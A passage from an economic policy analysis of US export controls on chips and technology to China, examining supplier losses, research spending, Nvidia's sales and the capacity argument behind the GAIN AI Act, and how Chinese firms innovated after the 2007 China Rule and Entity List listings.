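The total is a rough estimate because suppliers' returns varied widely. In a quarter of the cases, the supplier's shares did at least 2.3% better than predicted. Even if all 250 cases were independent, the average loss could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 3.8%, or about $65 billion to $200 billion in total. The true range is probably wider because the cases are not independent: a single listing often affected several suppliers at once.

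The $857 million figure is too large to describe a typical supplier. It is 2.5% of about $34 billion, but the median affected supplier had total assets of only $1.9 billion. A few very large suppliers account for most of the $130 billion total, which therefore depends heavily on whether their shares fell by as much as the other suppliers' shares did.

A share price reflects the profits investors expect a company to earn in all future years, with distant profits counting for less. If investors discount future profits at 8% a year, an $857 million loss in market value could mean that they expect the supplier to earn $69 million less a year permanently, or $215 million less a year for only five years. Share prices don't show which, and the difference matters for research because a lasting loss would weaken the incentive to do it, while a brief one would mainly reduce the cash available for it.

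Share prices also respond only to news, so if investors had expected the listing, prices would have fallen earlier and the measured loss would be too small. If the listing made investors fear further controls or retaliation by China, the measured loss would include those fears. The $130 billion is a fall in the suppliers' market value, not a year's lost sales. It also can't be treated as a loss to the world economy, because other companies may have gained what these suppliers lost.

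Liu, Ruan and Zheng found in *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* that shares in 160 American suppliers of Entity List companies fell 2.93% more than expected around the announcement. Shares in the listed companies' Chinese suppliers rose 3.48%. The American result is close to the New York Fed's, but it doesn't really confirm it independently, because both teams got their data on supply relationships from the same company and studied many of the same listings.

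Crosignani and colleagues found a similar shift in the accounts of foreign firms. The listed Chinese organisations replaced their lost American suppliers with Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers barely changed. Revenue at their existing suppliers in countries allied with the United States rose by 14% to 17% relative to other firms. Across all countries outside the United States, the gain was only 3% to 5% and statistically weak. A good part of what American suppliers lost therefore went to other suppliers rather than disappearing from the market.

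Supporters of controls draw a different lesson from the same transfer. CSIS's *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead—Or Protect It?* replies to Marco Macchiavelli, one of the New York Fed study's four researchers. It grants that controls reduce American firms' sales and profit, but argues that their position relative to competitors matters more, so the United States should stop foreign firms from taking the lost sales. The Entity List performed badly by that standard in the years the New York Fed study covers, because allied suppliers did take those sales. ASML, for example, kept selling chipmaking machines to Chinese firms for years before the Dutch government restricted the sales.

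### Huawei's suppliers

*Navigating Targeted Sanctions* (Bai and Li, 2026) examines the sanctions on Huawei and separates firms that made very different choices, which studies of sanctions often average together. BIS added Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates to the Entity List in May 2019, but repeatedly issued temporary licences that let much of the trade continue. The restrictions began to seriously limit trade in the second half of 2020, when those licences lapsed and BIS extended the Foreign Direct Product Rule to more goods made abroad for Huawei.

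Bai and Li compared 39 American suppliers of Huawei with 506 competitors from 2015 to 2023. On average, the suppliers' return on assets, which is operating profit as a share of what a firm owns, did not change relative to the competitors'. Their revenue did not change significantly either.

These estimates are too imprecise to contradict the New York Fed study. The margin of error on return on assets is about 2.5 percentage points either way, which is larger than the fall in operating profit of 1.6% of assets that Crosignani and colleagues found. The range for revenue is wider still, from a loss of about 11% to a gain of about 13%, and includes a loss of 8.6%.

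The average also includes ten firms that began to supply Huawei only in 2020 or later, so the restrictions had not cut them off from an existing customer. They saw an opportunity in the disrupted supply chain, and their return on assets rose by 4.5 percentage points relative to competitors. Bai and Li caution that this gain reflects which firms chose to enter. A company with little debt could take the risk, and presumably did so only if it expected a good profit.

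The older suppliers did less well, but not clearly worse than their competitors. The 15 that kept supplying Huawei throughout had a return on assets about one percentage point lower, which is well within the margin of error. Their revenue was significantly lower only in 2023, by about a fifth. The 14 that stopped did not fall significantly behind either. Suppliers with more alternative customers in Huawei's industry were more likely to stop, which helps explain why stopping did so little harm.

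The 14 firms in that last estimate stopped supplying Huawei in 2021, 2022 or 2023. The estimate excludes firms that stopped in 2020, when the restrictions began to bind, because there was too little data on them. A supplier that lost Huawei suddenly may have fared much worse than one that spent two years finding other buyers. The study is therefore better evidence that firms can adapt to a partial restriction than that a sudden ban does them no harm.

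### Research spending after the 2022 controls

Neither study measures the effect on research. The New York Fed study found that capital spending held steady, but this is only weak evidence that research did too. Capital spending pays for buildings and machines, while research spending goes largely to engineers' salaries, and affected suppliers did cut staff.

In a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Andreas Schumacher compared chip companies' research spending in the two years before the 2019 Huawei listing and the October 2022 controls with their spending in the two years after each measure. He studied the 30 companies in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index as of September 2024, and used what their managers had told investors in quarterly calls to identify which companies each measure had affected. Two companies were affected by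 both measures, and those affected by neither served as the comparison group.

After the Huawei listing, research spending rose by about 30% at both affected companies and the others. Patent filings rose by 21% at affected companies and by 12% at the others. After the 2022 controls, research spending rose by 68% at affected companies and by 27% at the others. Schumacher could not compare patents for the later period because patent offices publish applications only after 18 months. In investor calls after the Huawei listing, he found no manager who said it had reduced innovation. Managers have an incentive to sound confident on these calls, so the spending figures are stronger evidence.

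Schumacher suggests that the affected companies benefited most from the AI boom. The 2022 controls applied to them because they made advanced processors, memory or the tools to produce them, and data centres were buying those products in record amounts. ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the controls began. The comparison companies were less exposed to both the controls and the boom, so their 27% increase does not show what the affected companies would have spent on research without the controls. For this reason, the 41-percentage-point gap that a difference-in-differences calculation would attribute to the controls is not a reliable estimate of their effect, and Schumacher does not claim that it is.

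The affected companies' research spending rose by 68%. If the boom alone would have raised it by 90%, the controls left it almost 12% lower than it would otherwise have been. If the boom alone would have raised it by 60%, the controls left it 5% higher. The data are consistent with either possibility. It would be better to compare companies with similar AI sales but different dependence on China, though there may be too few of them to give a clear answer.

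Schumacher offers three further explanations. Governments in the United States, Europe, Japan and South Korea were promising subsidies to chip companies at the time. The affected companies kept their most innovative customers and suppliers, including the American cloud companies and TSMC. The leading firms also had large market shares and high profits, which could protect research budgets from a fall in sales. The last two are reasons to expect controls to harm research less in this industry than in others. The subsidies, like the boom, are a confounder, because the companies would have received them with or without controls.

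Two features of Schumacher's method probably make the results look more favorable. First, the sample comes from an index of leading companies drawn up in September 2024, which leaves out any that had shrunk or failed since 2022. Second, Schumacher averaged the companies' percentage increases without weighting them by size, to keep the largest from dominating, so a small company can have a large effect on the average. If one company raises its research spending from $100 million to $250 million and another raises it from $10 billion to $11 billion, the average increase is 80%, but total spending rises by only 11%.

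The 2019 comparison is less exposed to the AI boom, so its finding of no difference is more informative. But the temporary licences let much of the trade with Huawei continue until the second half of 2020, so the restriction was weak for more than half of Schumacher's two-year period after the listing. And if chip makers' patents lag demand by as much as the French manufacturers' did, a rise in filings by May 2021 is poor evidence that the listing did no harm.

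### Applied Materials in 2025 and 2026

Applied Materials (2025) reported that its revenue rose 4% to a record $28.37 billion in the financial year to October 2025, despite limits on its sales of chipmaking tools to China.

Research spending kept growing too. In the nine months to July 2026, Applied Materials (2026) spent $3.06 billion on research, development and engineering, 15% more than in the same months a year earlier. Revenue rose by 11%, so research took 12.7% of revenue, up from 12.3%. ITIF's assumption that research takes a fixed share of revenue fits this company fairly well over this period, when both research spending and revenue were rising.

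A fall in China's share of a company's sales does not by itself show that controls reduced the company's sales. Between the quarter to July 2025 and the quarter to July 2026, China's share of Applied Materials' sales fell from 35% to 28%, mainly because sales to the rest of the world rose by 39%. Sales to China fell by only 2%, from $2.55 billion to $2.51 billion. The Straits Times' *Applied Materials forecasts quarterly revenue above estimates on strong AI chip demand* (2026) reports that in the next quarter, sales to China rose by about 35% from a year earlier, to $2.64 billion, while China's share fell from 29% to 25%.

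Applied Materials' accounts suggest that it was not short of cash. In the nine months to July 2025, it spent $5.1 billion on dividends and share buybacks, almost twice what it spent on research. In the same months of 2026, it still spent $2.3 billion on them. The company could have paid for more research, so if lost Chinese sales held its research back, they probably did so by reducing its incentive to invest rather than by leaving it without the money.

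Here too, the boom makes it hard to tell how much suppliers would have sold without the restrictions. Chief executive Gary Dickerson expects demand for chip factory equipment to rise by more than 30% in 2027 and says customers want their tools sooner.

### Innovation among American suppliers

A company can spend more on research while inventing less. Two other teams looked at what suppliers produced. Anwar, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Export controls and innovation performance*, found that the Entity List reduced innovation among American suppliers of listed Chinese companies, while innovation increased at the listed companies themselves. They combined difference-in-differences with propensity score matching, which pairs each affected firm with an unaffected one whose characteristics made it about equally likely to be affected. They also examined whether research investment and company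 performance could explain the effects.

Liu and colleagues reached the same conclusion about the 160 American suppliers in their sample. They measured innovation in four ways: patent applications, citations from later patents, patents relative to accumulated research spending, and the patents' value as estimated from share prices. The third measure can help show whether research became less productive, because the ratio should stay roughly the same if a supplier's patents fall only because it spends less on research. But their conference poster reports that innovation output declined without giving the size of the decline for any measure.

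Patents are also an imperfect measure of invention. Chip companies keep many manufacturing methods secret, and a company that expects to sell less in China has less reason to patent there. Fewer patents could mean that companies invented less or just that they patented fewer of their inventions. Citations and estimated value help show whether the missing patents were important, although recent patents have had little time to collect citations.

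### Why the results differ

The studies look more contradictory than they are, because they ask about different firms and different losses:

| Study | Affected firms | Barred customers | Result for affected firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosignani and colleagues | 126 American suppliers in many industries | Chinese organisations on three BIS lists | Revenue down 8.6%, no significant change in capital spending |
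| Bai and Li | 39 American suppliers, 10 of them new | Huawei | No significant change in profit or revenue |
| Anwar and colleagues | American suppliers | Chinese companies on the Entity List | Less innovation |
| Liu and colleagues | 160 American suppliers | Chinese companies on the Entity List | Share prices down 2.93%, less innovation |
| CSIS, 2019 measure | Leading chip companies | Huawei | Research spending up about 30%, like other chip companies |
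| CSIS, 2022 measure | Leading chip companies | Chinese buyers of advanced chips and tools | Research spending up 68%, against 27% at other chip companies |

Estimates of lost sales probably depend heavily on which industries are studied. A maker of industrial machinery that loses a large Chinese customer in an ordinary year may struggle to replace it, whereas a leading chip company that lost Chinese sales in 2023 had American cloud companies competing for its products. An average over many industries therefore probably overstates the sales lost in advanced AI chips during the boom, and the chip results would be a poor guide to the effect of controls in a slump.

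The comparison groups differ just as much. The New York Fed study by Crosignani and colleagues compared affected suppliers with exporters of similar size in the same industry, and checked whether the two groups were already diverging in the three years before each listing. CSIS compared chip companies with other chip companies, but the AI boom made those groups diverge at almost the same time as the controls began. The New York Fed estimate is therefore the more credible measure of how a control affected suppliers, while the CSIS figures are better evidence of how much research chip companies were doing.

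The two can both be right. In the earlier model of research spending, an 8.6% loss of revenue would reduce research spending by 8.6%. If the 2022 controls had exactly that effect on the companies in the CSIS study, their research spending would have risen by 84% without the controls instead of 68%. The CSIS figures are consistent with a loss of that size. The loss of new technology would be smaller, at about 2% if b is 0.2 and 4% if b is 0.5.

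## Where withheld chips go when supply is short, and what buyers pay

The suppliers in the New York Fed study lost revenue because they did not replace the customers they lost, but AI chip makers have mostly had more orders than their factories could fill. Gregory Allen, an adviser at CSIS, argued in Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* that since 2022 buyers have wanted more Nvidia chips than TSMC could make. He concluded that any chips Nvidia would have sold to China without controls would have come at the expense of customers elsewhere, especially in the United States. If he is right, a ban changes who gets the chips but not how many Nvidia sells.

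### A ban when the factories are full

Suppose the world's factories can make 100 AI chips a month. At a price of P thousand dollars per chip, buyers in the open market want 150 − P chips, and buyers in a country that may face a ban want 50 − 0.5P. Together they want 200 − 1.5P, which equals 100 when the price is about $66,700. If the government bans sales to the second group, the price must fall to $50,000 for open-market buyers to take all 100 chips.

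| | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $66,700 | $50,000 |
| Chips to open-market buyers | 83.3 | 100 |
| Chips to restricted buyers | 16.7 | 0 |
| Total chips sold | 100 | 100 |
| Revenue | $6.67 million | $5.00 million |

Sellers sell as many chips as before, but their revenue falls by a quarter, or $1.67 million. Buyers keep most of that lost revenue. Open-market buyers gain $1.53 million from paying less and getting more chips. Restricted buyers lose $0.28 million, the difference between what their chips were worth to them and what they paid. The net loss is $0.42 million, or 4% of what the chips were worth to all buyers before the ban. This loss occurs because 16.7 chips go to buyers who value them at $50,000 to $66,700 instead of buyers who value them at $66,700 to $100,000.

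This result depends on sellers running factories at full capacity, and a single dominant seller might not. After the ban, such a seller would earn $5.63 million from 75 chips at $75,000 each, more than the $5 million it would earn from 100 chips at $50,000 each. It would then sell a quarter fewer chips, and open-market buyers would pay more than before the ban. Nvidia has a large enough market share that this is a reasonable concern.

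If the shortage were worse and the factories could make only 60 chips, the ban would lower the price from $93,300 to $90,000 and revenue by less than 4%. The seller would no longer be tempted to hold chips back, because doing so would lose money. So the harm to the seller depends heavily on how far demand exceeds supply.

### Queues instead of higher prices

Chip makers sometimes charge less than the highest price at which they could sell their whole output. Suppose the seller in the example charges everyone $40,000 per chip. Open-market buyers want 110 chips and restricted buyers want 30, but the factories can make only 100, so 40 orders go unfilled. After a ban, open-market buyers still want 110, so the seller still sells 100 chips for $4 million and loses nothing. Unfilled orders drop to 10, and open-market buyers get more chips at the same price as before.

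Nvidia's recent conduct looks more like this case. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the company has been absorbing higher component costs to honour prices it had already agreed with customers. As a result, it expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72%. It plans new prices for its next financial year, but a company that always charged as much as buyers would pay would have raised them already.

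Rationing also gives the seller power over its customers. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that supports chip controls, told Transformer that AI companies avoid speaking out on chip policy because Nvidia could move them to the back of the line. MacKenzie is not a neutral source, but Nvidia could only do this if customers were already waiting for chips.

### What happens once companies can build more factories

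Both versions of the example hold capacity fixed, which is realistic for a year or two at most. Suppose supplying one more chip costs $60,000, including a share of the factory. Without a ban, the price of $66,700 makes expansion worthwhile, and companies add capacity until they can make 110 chips and the price has fallen to $60,000. With a ban, the price of $50,000 does not cover the cost of replacing worn-out machines, so output gradually falls to 90 chips and the price rises to $60,000.

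The world ends up with 20 fewer chips, the number that restricted buyers would have bought, and open-market buyers lose their discount. If unit costs also fall as volume rises, as chip makers argue, open-market buyers eventually pay more than they would have without the ban. The capacity argument is therefore sound only while the shortage lasts, and critics have a much better case against a ban that outlasts it.

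The present shortage may last a while. Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. Of the $390 billion, $203 billion is for the financial year ending in January 2028 and $118 billion is for later years. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, notes that Nvidia's last two quarterly forecasts both assumed no revenue from data-centre processors in China. So Nvidia was committing to a very large expansion based on demand elsewhere. It might have ordered still more if it could have sold freely to China, but its accounts don't show whether it would have.

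### Nvidia's accounts

Nvidia's H20 was hard to redirect to other buyers because customers who could buy better chips had little reason to want this weakened one. When the US government began to require a licence for it in April 2025, Nvidia had large stocks and had ordered parts for more. It took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments that it no longer expected to use. The following quarter, Nvidia reported about $650 million of H20 sales to a customer outside China, which recovered some of the loss. A manufacturer can switch factory capacity to another product but cannot convert finished chips, so a sudden rule wastes the memory and packaging in those left unsold.

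Nvidia kept growing despite the charge. Its *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) reported revenue of $57 billion for the quarter to October, up 62% from a year earlier. The H20 brought in only about $50 million of that, even though the government had relented in July 2025.

Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026. Licensed sales to China of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, accounted for $2.4 billion, or 2%. Nvidia has since stopped those shipments, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Colette Kress, the finance chief who was then also running the company, did not explain why, so US controls may not explain the loss of all $2.4 billion in sales.

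A day after the government announced the remote access rule, Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter, with no such sales to China. Analysts had expected $125.25 billion on average, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia ‘no longer’ shipping Hopper data centre AI chips to China*. The forecast is 12% above the previous quarter's revenue, but the coming quarter is a week longer, so revenue per week would rise only 4%, from $8.9 billion to $9.3 billion. Sales elsewhere would still more than make up for the lost sales to China.

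Kress gave the capacity argument as the reason, saying of the new rule in NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'* that "with demand far exceeding supply, we expect our performance to remain strong". Kress had a motive to say this to calm investors, but the statement also counts as an admission against Nvidia's own case, because the company had spent years telling governments that controls would hurt it.

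Controls could cost Nvidia more than the $2.4 billion. Its filings report $11.05 billion of revenue from customers based in China and Hong Kong, equal to 9.5% of the October quarter's total. This figure can include equipment that those customers use or resell abroad, and products that need no licence. Rules on Chinese companies' overseas data centres could also apply to some of those sales.

The $2.4 billion also doesn't measure what Nvidia would have sold in China without controls. Reuters' *Nvidia sounds out TSMC on new H200 chip order* (2025) reported that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026, at around $27,000 each. That comes to about $54 billion, a quarter of Nvidia's revenue of $215.9 billion for the financial year to January 2026. But Nvidia had only 700,000 of the chips in stock, and the Chinese government had not yet agreed to let any in.

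Four quarters of Hopper sales at the October rate would be $9.6 billion, or 1.2% of the $795.6 billion in world chip sales that LaRocca reported for 2025. The full $54 billion would be 6.8%. The total for 2026 is not yet known, but both shares must be smaller that year, because Nvidia's revenue alone was $58.8 billion higher in the October quarter than a year earlier. As long as the factories are full, other customers would spend most of even the larger sum on the same capacity.

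### Which inputs were scarce

The capacity argument depends on chips for China using the same scarce inputs as chips for everyone else, not just on a general shortage.

In 2025, complaints about supply were mostly about advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its stacks of memory. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Keep the GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* (2025), a letter to Senate leaders, cites analysts who expected packaging to remain a bottleneck through 2028. It also notes that in late 2024 Nvidia's Blackwell chips were sold out for about the next year.

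By November 2026 the shortage had spread. IT Masters Mag's *Nvidia Q3 2027* reports that Kress named wafers, packaging and substrates (the small boards that finished chips sit on) as critical components whose supply Nvidia was working to expand. Memory supply had become at least as pressing a problem. Nvidia attributed the latest rise in its supply commitments mainly to multi-year memory contracts, and Kress said the company might pay suppliers in advance to speed up their expansion.

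Chips for China use these inputs. TSMC makes the H200 on its 4-nanometre process, and like Nvidia's newer chips, it needs advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* concluded that extra Chinese demand would compete directly with existing customers. It also said Nvidia might raise its prices enough to cover the 25% fee President Trump attached to the sales. Such a rise is possible in principle, since lifting the ban raises the price by a third in the first worked example, though the rise is under 4% with a severe shortage.

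Nvidia's actions in early 2026 are better evidence than any forecast. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Halts H200 Production on China Uncertainty* (2026), citing the Financial Times and Reuters, reports that the company stopped making H200s and moved the TSMC capacity to Vera Rubin, its newest generation, which OpenAI and Google were eager to buy. Nvidia could reportedly move the capacity back within about three months. This is the reallocation Allen described, though doubts about Beijing's approval contributed as much to it as American rules did.

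The same episode weakens the claim that the later sales to China deprived other buyers of chips. At $27,000 each, the October quarter's $2.4 billion in sales comes to about 89,000 H200s. Reuters put the stock at 700,000 in December 2025, while the Financial Times counted only 250,000 ever made. Those figures are hard to reconcile, but either would have covered the quarter's sales without new production. If the chips came from stock, ending the shipments would free some older H200s but hardly any factory space.

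Chip supply may also stop being the main limit on new data centres. Kress said land, electricity and buildings limit how fast customers can add them. Many of the neoclouds, smaller companies that rent out AI computing power, are growing faster than their finances can support. If customers outside China cannot house or pay for more chips, they will no longer buy everything the factories make, and a ban will start to reduce total sales. Nvidia had not reached that point in November 2026.

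### The fight over the GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act would have written the capacity argument into law. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed it in 2025 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. It would have required American chip makers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China or another "country of concern", and to show that they were not giving foreign buyers better prices. American Action Forum's *The GAIN AI Act in Context* says the government would have presumed against a licence unless the company certified that no American buyer was seeking the chips. Elizabeth Warren, the Democratic co-sponsor, said in *Statement by Senator Elizabeth Warren* that the aim was to keep small businesses and start-ups from having to wait behind China's technology giants.

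Nvidia denied that its sales to China made anyone wait for chips. A spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that its sales abroad "do not deprive U.S. customers of anything" (*'Doomer science fiction'*, 2025). Nvidia also said that selling the H20 did not affect its supply of other products. Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backed the bill, was unconvinced. McGrail told Transformer that the H20 uses the same components and factories as chips for American customers, so Nvidia could make more Blackwells instead.

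Supporters could quote Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who told investors in August 2025 that "everything's sold out". Nvidia later distinguished between selling chips and renting them in the cloud. The technology analyst Paul Triolo similarly argued, in a blog post that Transformer cites, that long waits may be normal for advanced chips and that heavy demand for rented chips does not prove Nvidia cannot supply new ones.

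Americans for Responsible Innovation answered that if there is no shortage, Nvidia can serve every American buyer and then export freely, so the bill does it little harm. If there is a shortage, exports to China do leave fewer chips for American buyers. I think this is mostly right, but supply can be short for one product and ample for another, as with Rubin chips and leftover H200s. Proving that no American wants a chip also takes time and paperwork, even when it is true.

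Opponents emphasised the paperwork. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, by the trade lawyer Thomas Howell, warned that licensing reviews could slow deliveries to both American and foreign customers. Howell also said there was no shortage, citing the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, who said in July 2025 that there were more than enough chips for the next couple of years. Allen, also at CSIS, argued the reverse. Kress's description of demand "far exceeding supply" has since settled the question of a shortage in Allen's favour, at least for late 2026.

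Howell's other objection is harder to dismiss. Controls have led American firms to design less capable chips for export, which Howell calls innovation in reverse. This work takes up months that engineers could have spent improving chips. The H20 charge shows that the weakened chips can also suddenly lose almost all their value.

American Action Forum, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, doubted that the bill would help the small buyers it was meant to help. It said start-ups and universities struggle with cost, opaque prices and long waits, while most advanced chips go to a few very large cloud companies that rent them out. Nvidia's accounts support the claim that sales are concentrated, since the largest cloud companies paid $60.1 billion of its $107.6 billion data-centre revenue in the October quarter. These companies would probably have taken most of any chips diverted from China,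 and smaller firms would have benefited mainly through cheaper or more plentiful rentals.

American Action Forum's warning about lost markets is weaker. Its figures for what South Korean, European and Taiwanese firms could gain match ITIF's, which assume that American companies lose every chip sale to China. The GAIN AI Act would not have ended all of those sales.

Nvidia led the lobbying that removed the bill from the defence package at the end of 2025, with White House support. Much of the bill's substance returned weeks later in the January 2026 rule on H200 exports. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the exporter's promise not to delay American orders covers all its advanced chips, not only the model it is exporting. A company that cannot meet demand might still be able to keep this promise, because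 the rule takes "normal lead times" into account and a long wait may not count as a delay if long waits are usual.

Huang has since moved closer to the bill's supporters, at least in words. He told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that America should always get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Banks replied that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against a bill that would do this. Eastland reports that Huang said he did not know the bill's details.

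### What chip buyers pay

Chinese buyers pay the most for computing power. Reuters reported that an eight-chip H200 module would cost them about 1.5 million yuan through official channels and more than 1.75 million on the grey market. The weaker H20 module had cost about 1.2 million. Since the H200 has roughly six times the H20's performance, each yuan spent on it at the official price buys nearly five times as much computing power. A rule that leaves buyers only the H20 therefore makes computing power much more expensive, even though the module itself has a lower price.

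Some withheld chips still reach China through the grey market. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites investigations that found at least $1 billion of smuggled high-end Nvidia chips over three months in 2025. Those chips reduced the supply for other customers, just as licensed exports would have.

In theory, the controls should let buyers elsewhere pay less, or at least wait less. Any such benefit has been too small to notice beside the effects of the boom. Nvidia is preparing to raise prices, citing higher component and manufacturing costs. People who use AI services have fared better. Kress said the price of tokens, the pieces of text AI companies bill for, had fallen by almost 60% since May 2026.

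### Why phones and computers cost more

The chip shortage affects consumers mainly through the supply of memory. Android Authority reported on 3 December 2026 that the market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of the available memory capacity. IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise by about 29% in 2026, and shipments of both phones and PCs to fall by about 14% that year and further in 2027.

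The average phone price can rise 29% without every phone costing 29% more, because the average also rises when the cheapest phones disappear. IDC expects manufacturers to ship only about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. If shops sell ten phones at $150 and ten at $650, the average price is $400. Removing five of the cheap ones raises the average by 21% to $483 without changing any price, but it still hurts people who could only afford those phones.

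Limits on selling AI chips to China are a poor explanation for any of this. If the factories run full with or without the limits, they make about as many AI chips and use about as much memory either way, so the limits don't reduce the memory left for phones. Lifting them would, if anything, add Chinese orders to a market already short of memory and push phone prices up. Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China are also small compared with its overall growth. Its quarterly revenue grew by $58.8 billion in a year, about 25 times those sales.

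Controls on chipmaking tools are a more plausible cause. Memory makers need these tools too, so if the controls have kept Chinese firms from adding capacity, they have worsened the shortage for phone buyers everywhere. How much worse depends on how quickly those firms could otherwise have expanded, which IDC's forecast does not cover. The Match Act, now before Congress, would tighten the limits on tools further, when memory is already scarcer than it was when the government first imposed them.

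## Whether firms cut off from US technology innovate more or less

Controls on chipmaking tools hold back Chinese factories less if Chinese firms can develop the missing technology themselves. A firm that loses access to American technology may do more research because it now has to develop what it used to buy, an effect economists call induced innovation. Or it may do less because its research relied on American parts, software or colleagues.

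Suppose a Chinese machine maker earns $4 million a year from machines that contain an imported electronic controller. It could develop its own controller for $20 million and save $1 million a year. If the firm wants a 10% annual return, that saving is worth only $10 million, so it keeps importing. If an export control cuts off the supply, the firm cannot sell its machines without developing a controller. Doing so would now bring in $5 million a year, which is worth $50 million, so the firm starts the research. But if the control also cuts off the software and engineers the project needs, and the cost rises to $60 million, the firm drops the project and stops making the machines.

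### The 2007 China Rule

The best-known evidence for induced innovation comes from a control that is much older than the ones on AI chips. In June 2007, BIS introduced the China Rule, which covered certain goods with both civilian and military uses. American exporters needed a licence to send them to China if they knew, or should have known, that the goods were for military use. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, studied how Chinese importers responded. (They are a different team from Liu, Ruan and Zheng, who studied American suppliers.)

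BIS had published a draft in July 2006 that covered 77 customs product categories. After public comments, it dropped 18 and controlled the other 59, which included jet engines, computer-controlled lathes, lasers and optical fibres. The dropped products included textile machinery, diagnostic reagents and optical instruments for inspecting semiconductor wafers. Liu and colleagues compared Chinese firms that had imported any controlled product before 2007 with firms that had imported at least one dropped product but no controlled ones. They used difference-in-differences on about 10,000 firms between 2000 and 2013.

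The rule reduced affected firms' imports of controlled goods from the United States by an estimated 89.5%. Many American exporters could not tell which Chinese buyers had military ties, so they avoided any sale that might break the law. Suppliers in other countries did not make up for the lost supply, and the firms' total imports of controlled goods fell by 55.4%. Meanwhile, the firms' research spending rose by 49.1%, their patent applications by 41.3% and their number of active inventors by 30.4%. Patent applications related to the controlled products rose by 65.1%, and those on other subjects by 41.6%. The increase in patenting lasted for at least six years.

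These percentages represent small numbers of patent applications. By the paper's conversion method, the typical importer went from 0.24 applications a year to 0.34, or one extra every ten years. Nearly four in five of the extra applications were unrelated to the controlled products.

Before 2007, about two-thirds of the firms reported no research spending in a typical year. To keep them in the analysis, the study used a transformation that resembles a logarithm but accepts zeros. The resulting 49.1% estimate combines firms that began doing research with firms that did more of it, and its size depends partly on the units of measurement. It therefore does not mean that total research spending rose by half. The share of firms that did any research, which is easier to interpret, rose by 3.6 percentage points from 32%.

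### Why the dropped products are an imperfect comparison

BIS chose the 18 products using three ranked criteria: their military usefulness, the size of American exports, and whether China could buy them elsewhere. The comparison would be almost ideal if the choice had been random, but BIS dropped some products because they mattered less to the military. The Chinese government is also interested in anything useful to its armed forces, and it might have paid for more research in those fields even without the American rule. The study would then attribute to the rule patents that the Chinese government had encouraged.

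The large rise in unrelated patents fits this explanation about as well as it fits Liu and colleagues' preferred explanation that firms adapted by innovating broadly.

Some evidence counts against this objection. The two groups' research and patenting did not diverge before 2007, and private firms account for the overall increase. But only 972 of the roughly 71,000 observations in that comparison come from state-owned firms, too few to show how those firms responded. The results also hold after adjustments for ownership, industry concentration, trade and tariffs, although none of these directly measures government support for research.

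The study also uses two other ways of choosing comparison firms, and these weaken different parts of the result. Pairing each affected firm with a very similar unaffected one still shows a strong rise in patents, but the rise in research spending shrinks to about 10% and is no longer statistically significant. Weighting the comparison firms to reproduce the affected firms' earlier trends still shows a significant rise in research spending, but not in total patents. Only the number of active inventors and the number of patents related to the controlled products rise significantly in both checks. The rise in product-related patents is the most convincing part of the study, because the rule was also most likely to induce patents of that kind.

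Separately, some of the estimated 89.5% fall in imports would probably have appeared without any rule, because of how the comparison firms were defined. They had imported none of the 59 controlled products before 2007, so their imports of those products could only stay at zero or rise. An affected firm that bought one lathe in 2003 and never needed another would count as having reduced its imports. Liu and colleagues also compared controlled and dropped products directly, which should avoid this problem. They again found that imports fell, but the estimates were much less certain.

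The study's largest figure is a 361% rise in patent applications related to controlled products among Chinese companies that made those products and sold them to the affected importers. These applications rose from about 0.02 per company a year to 0.09, or roughly 95 extra applications a year across 1,321 suppliers. The suppliers' total patent applications did not rise significantly, so they may mainly have redirected their research.

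Even that is doubtful because of how the researchers found the suppliers. They used tax invoices that begin in 2014, seven years after the rule. A company that had learned to make a controlled product by then could be in the sample because it had succeeded, while one that had tried and failed would be missing. The comparison suppliers also worked in other industries, and a maker of textile machinery has little reason to patent jet engine parts with or without an export control. As patenting grew across China, patents related to the controlled products would have risen faster among the companies that already made them.

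### Firms on the Entity List

Research on Chinese firms that BIS named individually has produced a different result. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2025), a World Bank study that first appeared in 2024, identified 182 firms on the Entity List in a worldwide patent database and compared them with firms in the same sector that had similar patenting histories. Its main estimates cover firms that BIS added between 2013 and 2019.

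Patent applications at the Entity List firms fell by 9.9% relative to the comparison firms. Weighted by how often later patents cited them, applications fell by 14.0%, so the firms' patents also became less influential. Applications to the American, European and international patent offices fell by about 16%. This figure may exaggerate the loss of inventions, since the firms may have filed less abroad partly because they expected to sell less there.

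The size of the effect is uncertain. BIS added firms in different years, which can distort an ordinary difference-in-differences estimate. Under a method designed for this problem, total applications fell by about 24% and high-technology ones by 21%. The two sets of results agree on the direction, and Cao and colleagues call them consistent, but the estimate from this method is more than twice the ordinary one. In the ordinary estimate, high-technology applications did not fall significantly.

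### Lost collaboration with American inventors

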